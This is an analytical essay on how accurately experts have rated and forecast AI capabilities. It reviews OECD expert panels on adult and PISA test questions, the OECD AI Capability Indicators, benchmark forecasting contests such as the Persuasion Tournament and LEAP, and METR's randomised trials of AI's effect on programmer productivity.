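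Using a test designed for people caused a different problem. One question asks how many bottles are in a package that hides many of them. Most adults find this easy, and a computer could do it easily if it only had to count. Yet in 2016 the experts gave AI its lowest rating on this question because they doubted that it could recognise the bottles, so the rating reflected AI's vision more than its numeracy. In 2021 the OECD asked experts which parts of a task AI could do, but few answered and the OECD later dropped the question.

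The discussions had less effect on the published scores than the organisers had hoped. As in a Delphi study, the experts saw the group's results and could change their answers after the meeting. According to Baret and colleagues, many said during the meeting that they would now rate some questions differently, but none of them changed their answers in the survey. The published scores therefore show what the experts thought before the discussions.

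### Would a larger panel have helped?

In 2022 the OECD moved on to school science and gave 20 published PISA questions to 12 of its regular experts. It then tried to recruit a much larger group to see whether more experts would give a different or more reliable answer.

The organisers approached about 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries, most of them recommended by the regular experts, but only 44 answered the first email. The organisers divided these 44 at random into four groups of 11 and offered one group EUR 800, one co-authorship of a report, one both, and one nothing. They also recruited 19 graduate students, offering each EUR 250. The survey was completed by 33 people, 15 of them students.

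Money seems to have persuaded more people to finish than co-authorship did. More than half of the group promised only EUR 800 finished, compared with fewer than one in five of those promised only co-authorship. With 11 people in each group, that difference could be as small as four people. The group promised both had the highest completion rate. Those who finished said that interest in the assessment had motivated them most, but nobody knows what would have persuaded the others. Baret and colleagues also found that people in industry often felt unable to take part because of business secrecy, so a higher fee might not have persuaded them.

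The two panels' average confidence that AI could solve the science questions was fairly similar:

| Difficulty | 12 regular experts | 33 new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded from this that adding more experts contributes little, and decided to rely on small groups. Small groups clearly save time and money, but the trial is weak evidence about how panel size affects ratings. The new raters had not seen the questions in advance or worked on the earlier tests, and nearly half were students. Adding similar people to a panel should make its average steadier without lowering it, so the gaps probably reflect these differences between the raters or chance. Individual averages varied by about 16 points, which gives the difference between groups of 12 and 33 a standard error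 of about 5 points. A gap of 11 points on the hard questions would therefore be somewhat unusual by chance, but not extraordinary.

### The 16 questions that GPT-3.5 also answered

In 2023 the OECD compared the experts' science ratings with GPT-3.5's results. GPT-3.5 had attempted 16 of the rated questions and solved 12, including all those at Levels 1 and 2. The experts had given 11 of those 12 a high rating and the other one 47%. They had also rated two of the four questions GPT-3.5 failed as more likely solvable than not, at 55% and 62%.

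| | Experts thought AI could probably solve it | Experts thought AI probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 solved it | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 failed | 2 | 2 |

The OECD took this as evidence that experts can correctly judge what current AI can do. The experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, if a rating above 50% counts as a yes. But someone who knew nothing about AI could have got 12 right by saying yes to every question. If the experts' answers had been unrelated to the results, they would still have matched at least this well by chance about 14% of the time. The ratings may contain more information than a simple yes or no, but 16 questions are too few to show much.

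The comparison is also imperfect because the experts were judging what engineers could build with existing techniques, while GPT-3.5 took the test without that extra work. Its two unexpected failures therefore don't prove the experts wrong, because a system built for the test might have succeeded. Its unexpected success is better evidence of a mistake, since it shows that AI could already solve that question. However, the panel's average rating of 47% was close to undecided.

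The OECD also tested GPT models on PISA reading and mathematics questions. The experts had not rated those questions, but their ratings on the adult test offer a rough comparison. They had put AI well above the average adult in literacy, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat the average student in reading. In numeracy, they had put AI at 66%, also above the average adult's 57%. But GPT-3.5 solved only 35% of the PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students solved 51% on average.

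The experts who were optimistic about numeracy may have expected too much, or a year of tailored development might have closed the gap. The two tests also have different questions and are meant for people of different ages, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

Some OECD pages give other figures for what look like the same GPT tests. Schleicher's *ChatGPT and PISA* reports a mathematics score of 28% in March 2022, and a copy of the same post gives 46% for March 2023. On those figures, GPT improved by 18 points instead of five. The OECD also gives two release dates for GPT-3.5, March 2022 in its chapter on the science ratings and November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, in *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*. Anyone using these results to measure the speed of progress would first need to check that they come from the same tasks and the same version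 of the model.

### The forecast for 2026

For every literacy and numeracy question, a majority of the 2021 panel also thought that AI would be able to solve it by 2026. The four mathematics specialists gave a single answer for the whole numeracy test, and they also expected AI to pass. In 2016, three experts had been much more cautious about difficult numeracy questions, expecting AI to solve only 40% of those at Level 4 or above by 2026. All three had been among the most sceptical about AI's numeracy at the time, so a different three might have been more optimistic.

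The OECD reported the 2021 forecast as a score of 100%, which means that on every question, more experts expected AI to succeed than to fail. Those experts could have been uncertain about every question. If eight of the 11 experts had 75% confidence in AI on each question and the other three had 25%, the majority method would still give 100%, although the panel's average confidence would be only 61% and even the eight optimists would expect AI to get about a quarter of the questions wrong.

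The most direct check would be to give current systems all 113 adult questions. To match the original instructions, one system would have to answer all the literacy questions and another all the numeracy questions, but the testers could adapt both systems first. If a system failed, people could still argue about whether the testers had adapted it well enough.

Later results on school questions provide some indirect evidence. PISA-Bench contains 122 school questions that need an image, and GPT-4o got 71% of them right in English without any special preparation. Questions with pictures and graphs had worried many of the numeracy raters, so this result makes the pessimists' doubts about mixed formats look less convincing. But neither the model nor the questions are the right ones for testing the forecast, and the result doesn't show that AI can now pass the whole adult test.

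### Why the OECD turned to direct measures

After these studies, the OECD decided to make more use of direct tests of AI. One reason was that experts needed hours to rate the questions, and the OECD would have had to repeat the exercise every few years. In 2022 it also asked experts to rate practical tasks from occupations such as nursing and product design, and their ratings again varied a lot.

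The experts also based many of their ratings on benchmarks they already knew. The organisers could look at that evidence directly instead of relying on each expert's memory.

The experts' ratings did not converge, even when their explanations did. In the numeracy discussion, they largely agreed about what existing methods could do, but the published score didn't reflect that agreement. If organisers relied on the discussion instead, they would have to decide what the group had agreed on, and readers couldn't check their summary as easily as a set of ratings.

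The OECD still needed experts to interpret benchmark results and to assess qualities of the tests such as validity, consistency and fairness. It also expected to need their judgement where few tests exist, because companies see little profit in automating a task or because the task is clearly beyond current AI.

### The capability indicators

This combination of tests and expert judgement led to the OECD AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in June 2025. According to the OECD, more than 50 experts worked on them over five years. The indicators cover nine abilities: language, vision, robotic intelligence, social interaction, manipulating objects, creativity, problem solving, learning and memory, and critical thinking, including about one's own thinking.

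Each ability has a five-level scale, with the hardest things for AI at the top. Experts compare the available evidence with the description of each level and decide which level AI has reached. They no longer have to imagine a system that a team might build in a year. This also makes their ratings much easier to challenge, because someone who disagrees can point to a test result that the experts overlooked or misread.

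Experts can still have a version of the old argument about narrow and broad abilities. Suppose a model does very well on a benchmark of news articles but often misunderstands legal contracts. One expert may think it has reached a certain level of language ability, while another may want it to do well on many more kinds of text first. A detailed description of the level can reduce this disagreement, but somebody still has to judge whether the tests cover enough of the ability.

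Five levels are also a coarse measure of a fast-moving technology. A model may improve a great deal without reaching the next level, then reach it after a small further improvement. A minister who follows only the levels would see no change for years and then a sudden jump. A finer scale would show more of the progress, but the experts would have to justify finer distinctions, and their earlier ratings suggest they would find this difficult.

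In a technical report, the OECD explains its methods and responds to comments from computer scientists and policy makers. The report includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the trial version. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for 2026. Updates matter because the original ratings left out the newer reasoning models.

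The OECD has also begun to compare the indicators with the demands of different jobs. The OECD (2026) exposure measure shows that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robots and machine vision. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the measure includes an AI Capability Gap Index, and office and administrative support jobs are the closest match to what AI can do now. The OECD cautions that the effects on work will also depend on factors such as regulation and how employers organise work.

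Such comparisons have the same weaknesses as the scales. The levels are ordered, but the step from level 2 to level 3 in language isn't necessarily as large as the same step in manipulation. Averaging the gaps can also mislead. Suppose AI meets all the requirements of a pipe fitter's job except manipulation, where it is two levels short. The average gap over the nine abilities is only about 0.2 of a level, which makes the job look almost ready for AI even though AI still can't fit pipes.

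## How well have experts predicted later test results?

The OECD's experts expected AI to pass the adult tests by 2026, but checking that would require giving current systems all 113 questions. Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check because developers and evaluators frequently publish new scores. In most of the contests and surveys since 2021, forecasters underestimated the scores AI went on to achieve. Earlier forecasts were more evenly split between too high and too low, and people have often expected too much of AI on subjects other than benchmarks.

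### Early forecasts of AI milestones

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a top-forty song. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities checked which of these tasks AI had done in public. The researchers' median answers implied that AI would have done about nine by then. Rethink Priorities counted ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because several cases were debatable.

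Experts can get the total right but pick the wrong tasks, so Rethink Priorities also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. As a group, they therefore had the overall pace about right.

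They were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the researchers. AI had done three of the seven tasks that the researchers gave a chance between 50% and 89%, and six of the 20 they put between 10% and 49%. The scoring was a little harsh, because Rethink Priorities usually rounded a forecast down to the nearest probability the researchers had named. But the errors also showed clear patterns, with AI moving faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The researchers had given AI a 90% chance of mastering the game Angry Birds within six years, and it still hadn't done so.

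The count stops in early 2023, and some of the later predicted dates now look too cautious. In 2016 the researchers gave AI a 10% chance of winning the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, within 15 years. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a different competition, for school students.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, provides a larger early record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts there on 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Between 25 and 100 people had forecast each one, and the site combined their answers into a probability distribution. Over all 69 questions, the true values fell evenly across the percentiles of these distributions, with as many in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth,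 as expected from a crowd with no bias.

That balance hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that. When the crowd expected too much, it was often badly wrong, and the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

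The other questions were poor measures of how AI does in the world, so the results don't show that it does better on tests. Several were about the 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI training. The number of new papers in a six-month period depends partly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT.

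The crowd was not very accurate either. Its log score averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's numerical questions. A forecaster who treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat that baseline, which is better than it may seem, since even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice would beat it on only two rolls in three. In an earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament, top forecasters and AI safety experts did much better on the 11 numerical questions, scoring 1.77, and showed no bias, but there were too few questions to assess benchmarks separately.

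Forecasters made larger errors in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran between 2021 and 2023. Models reached scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, that the forecasters had considered very unlikely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters on the site Hypermind were furthest off, and Metaculus and Steinhardt himself came closest. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate the scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a different ranking, with the experts further off than the forecasters. Both accounts are second-hand, and they agree only that the forecasts were too low.

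### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, allows a better comparison between specialists and superforecasters. According to Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and could revise their answers. The institute recruited the experts partly through organisations that study existential risk, so they don't represent their fields. The experts also came from several fields, including 14 from biological risk, so the AI specialists' forecasts about AI come from far fewer than 80 people.

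By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the results concerned what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chance that each group had assigned to the outcome that AI reached:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
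| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with an average chance of 25% should happen about a quarter of the time, and here all four happened.

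The domain experts' forecasts about AI were much closer than the superforecasters', but the experts may simply have expected more from the technology in their own field. Specialists in green technology also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among the superforecasters and $3.50 among the specialists. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. Over all the scored questions, the domain experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate.

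Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such rules. The median of the group's forecasts was much better than the typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

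### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

The same institute's LEAP panel began in 2025, when everyone already knew about the earlier surprises. Its benchmark forecasts were still mostly too low.

Experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey run between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

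That score is based on only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62%. The previous leaders had solved one problem each, though they had solved three different problems between them, so the median expert was predicting that the best system would go from one problem to two. The benchmark also changes its problems regularly, and later sets could be harder, but the institute's question will count the best result, which can no longer be below 33%.

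The panel's forecasts were closer for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. When the survey wave opened on 20 April 2026, the best published horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The forecasts may still turn out right, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

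The panel's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. The best models' horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, a pace that would bring them to around 6 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median expert saw an even chance of an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the May figure. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, although they had been more cautious about AI in 2022.

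Forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians, differed greatly between two groups. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast was that the best system would score 40% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. LEAP's experts, who are much more senior, answered months later, but most expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026.

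That last comparison comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist. He had forecast 32%, which he says was higher than most. In October 2026 he published a scorecard of his own and other people's forecasts over the previous 18 months. He found that scores on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September 2026, when he had expected 97% in 2030.

Most of Todd's figures that can be checked agree with their sources, including 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 and about 3 hours for the panel's METR forecast. But for LiveCodeBench Pro, he reports 53% by the end of 2025, while the institute reports 33%. The two figures may come from different sets of problems, but he doesn't explain the difference. Both are well above his forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 and the panel's 14%.

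One commentator, Todd, chose what to include in the scorecard. Its finding that nearly everyone was too cautious supports his March 2025 argument that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also lists his own failures. Two of the five LEAP forecasts he scored fell outside his stated range, both because he expected too little.

Forecasts about research mathematics may prove the least accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians are still checking it, which could take years, so the forecast can't be scored yet. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

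### When forecasters expected too much

The AI Digest survey's respondents expected fast progress as a group, but some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025. In the first row, 1 is the level of human experts.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
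|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 beat some of the starting scores, reaching 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Forecasters who had seen these results were therefore predicting a much smaller jump than the table suggests.

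SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions explained this. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems examined, or about one in six of the whole set. If no system could honestly score much above 84%, a forecast of 88% is weak evidence of how people judge AI progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) overestimated the result by more. Early in 2025, the median forecast from 15 people was 65.7%, and even the lower end of their middle range, 52%, was too high. They may have expected another leap as large as o3's. A later forecast of 42.4%, from 22 forecasters, was much closer to the result, but by then they could see some of the year's progress.

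Company leaders also tended to name dates that were too early. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. He doesn't list the statements behind this estimate, so it is a rough impression rather than a score. It also covers only the near future, so it can't show whether the same leaders are right about human-level AI by 2029.

Outside the benchmarks, the AI Digest forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion.

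Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right. They deserve some credit for not inferring large economic effects from benchmark scores. But national output changes slowly, and in the Persuasion Tournament, always predicting no change worked well for quantities like that. Someone who thought AI was useless could also have made the same correct forecast as someone who thought firms would be slow to adopt it.

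### Why did they expect too little on benchmarks?

One possible cause is arithmetical. Many people project a score by adding the same number of percentage points each year, but progress may be steadier when measured in *log-odds*. For a score *p*, these are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*L = ln(p / (1 − p))*

Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. The odds go from 1/9 to 1/4, so they have been multiplied by 2.25, and *L* has risen by 0.81. If *L* rises by the same amount every year, the odds grow by the same factor, to 0.5625 in the second year. Converting back gives 0.5625/1.5625, or 36%. The two methods then move apart:

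| Year | Adding 10 points a year | Adding 0.81 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 60% | 86% |

The item response theory that Jo and Wilson discuss gives a reason to expect this pattern. In it, the log-odds of a right answer equal *aθ* − *b*, where *θ* is ability, so they rise steadily as ability does. Todd says part of his own error came from a similar mistake, not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. That is roughly true in log-odds, where the steps are 0.71 and 0.81. His doubling rule fails at high scores, because going from 50% to 100% is an infinite step in log-odds.

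The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Extending that trend for another nine months gives 70% in percentage points and 91% in log-odds. Todd's figure for September 2026 is 94%, so the log-odds forecast was much closer. But the starting point mattered more than the formula, because someone who started from o3's 24%, announced in December 2024, would have predicted 53% by the first method and 55% by the second, both far too low. Epoch AI also corrected many of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, so the September 2026 score may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

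Using log-odds sometimes produces lower forecasts. Near the top of the scale, steady progress in log-odds means shrinking gains in points, so people who extrapolate in points will tend to forecast too high. That fits SWE-bench Verified, where the starting score was already above 70%. But it doesn't explain every overshoot, because some of those forecasters argued that scores rise fast in the middle of an S-shaped curve and still forecast too high.

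Forecasts may also have suffered from old information, since AI researchers don't necessarily follow results outside their own speciality. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities post found that, in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached.

A correct starting figure would have removed only part of the error in the revenue forecast. The survey organisers told participants that the three companies' revenue rate was $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, which closes only 40% of the gap between the forecast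 and the actual result. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth.

Caution about a recent change in the trend probably explains more of the error. According to Todd, progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The LEAP panel's seven-month doubling looks like similar caution. If a forecaster gives equal chances to a slow pace that leads to 3 hours and a fast one that leads to 6, her average is 4.5 hours, which will be wrong in either case. One such miss can come from sensible caution, but making the same adjustment year after year while the fast trend continues is harder to defend.

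Simply extending the trend has worked well in at least one other case, ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI models predict events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* fitted a straight line to past results and projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the models have probably caught up. That conclusion is less certain because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

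Publishing a benchmark may also speed up progress on it, because companies compete over the scores and can train their models for that kind of task. This might explain why the Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks but not growth in computing power or publications. The 2025 results fit this explanation less well. Anthropic often led its announcements with SWE-bench Verified, and some people's whole job was to raise scores on it, yet forecasters overestimated those scores. They underestimated Cybench scores the most, partly because they thought companies would hesitate to advertise a model's skill at attacking computers. The effect may be real, but forecasters who try to allow for it can easily misjudge it.

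### How much should a miss count against an expert?

Results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depended on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who was wrong about all four may have made only one mistake. The same applies to seed questions about a single model.

How surprising the Persuasion Tournament's four outcomes were depends on whether they were independent. If they were, the chance of all four would be the product of their forecast probabilities, about 1 in 500 for the domain experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. Either figure would count heavily against the forecasters. But if a single fast trend would bring about all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, which is 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for the experts and 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for the superforecasters. The right figure for each group is presumably somewhere in between.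 The superforecasters still did worse than the experts, but odds of 1 in 43 are a much weaker reason to distrust them than odds of 1 in 32,000.

The larger record has the same problem. Steinhardt's contest and the Persuasion Tournament both included MATH and MMLU, and many of the later benchmarks test mathematics or programming, where the newer reasoning models made the largest gains. A dozen low forecasts from 2021 to 2026 may therefore amount to only two or three independent surprises.

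It would therefore be rash to move every expert forecast earlier. In Rethink Priorities' calculation, dividing all the dates for the 2016 milestones by 1.5 made the forecasts worse than always saying 50%. The correction would have been even less suitable for hydrogen or carbon capture. But when a new AI benchmark has low scores and a clear recent trend, a reader has good reason to give that trend more weight than a typical panellist has.

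Experts' accuracy in predicting benchmark results is an even weaker guide to their views on more distant or larger matters. In the Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, accuracy was also similar among those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 and those who expected it later.

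One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI to take decades, mainly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. A high score on FrontierMath would not prove him wrong, though it would count heavily against someone who expected human-level AI to take decades because AI would struggle with hard mathematics.

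## How well do experts judge what AI changes in practice?

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Benchmark scores don't show how much AI helps people in their work. The best way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. In two such trials in 2025, experts who were asked to predict the result expected AI to help much more than it did.

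### Experienced programmers took longer with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, but they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

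METR asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the outcome. These experts had detailed information about the study and the projects, and METR paid them more if their predictions were accurate. The table converts everyone's answers into the time a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
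| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so the true slowdown may have been tiny, but a saving of nearly 40 minutes is far outside the interval.

The experts' forecasts were reasonable given earlier experiments, which had found that programmers finished tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But those experiments used artificial tasks. In the one with the largest gain, everyone wrote the same very basic web server, a kind of program that probably appears many times in AI training data. METR's programmers were working on projects that averaged over a million lines of code, and they had knowledge of those projects that the AI tools lacked. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings show that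 when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results.

The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time, which is harder to explain. They were good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody did the same task twice, so a programmer who spent two hours on a bug with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, and they may have mistaken that for speed.

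Becker and colleagues studied a special case, sixteen people working on projects they knew well, and warn that AI could save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three company experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those who got an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The assistant only suggested how to complete pieces of code. Less experienced developers gained most, though *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites more recent work in which the gains went mostly to experienced developers. A count of completed tasks can also rise because people split their work into smaller pieces, which METR avoided by having the programmers define each task before the coin toss.

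### Does the slowdown still hold?

AI probably no longer slows programmers down as it did in METR's first trial, but METR has struggled to measure its current effect. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI making no difference.

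METR (2026) thinks the true savings were larger than it measured, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some from joining.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her a quarter of her time. If she holds back from the study the five tasks that AI would speed up, METR will measure no saving. The actual bias was presumably much smaller, since most programmers didn't hold tasks back and few would have held back every task that suited AI.

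A reanalysis suggests that programmers have some idea of where AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up across all tasks in the second trial, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time. AI would therefore probably have sped up the tasks they withheld by more than the average.

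METR has since piloted a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the benefit of Fable 5 over Opus 4.6 on this task, but not the benefit of either model over no AI.

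Asking people is much easier than running a trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both can be true, because people use AI to do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, like building an interactive chart of data they could have read in a table.

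The survey answers may still be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be. The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (100/80), but it had made them 0.84 times as fast (100/119), so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents were wrong by the same factor, their threefold speed-up would really be about twofold. But people have had more practice with AI since then, and nobody knows whether they now judge its effects better.

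### When faster coding doesn't produce more software

Even a correct estimate of coding speed says little about how much more a company will produce. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work this out for Anthropic, which had reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He used a standard formula from economics:

*U = Mᵝ*

Here *M* is the increase in code, *β* is the share of time researchers used to spend on coding, and *U* is the increase in their total output. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, *U* is 2.83. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

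That second assumption is doubtful. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.83 times as much code for similar tasks when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves 4.4, and the formula then gives a roughly 2.1-fold increase in output. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

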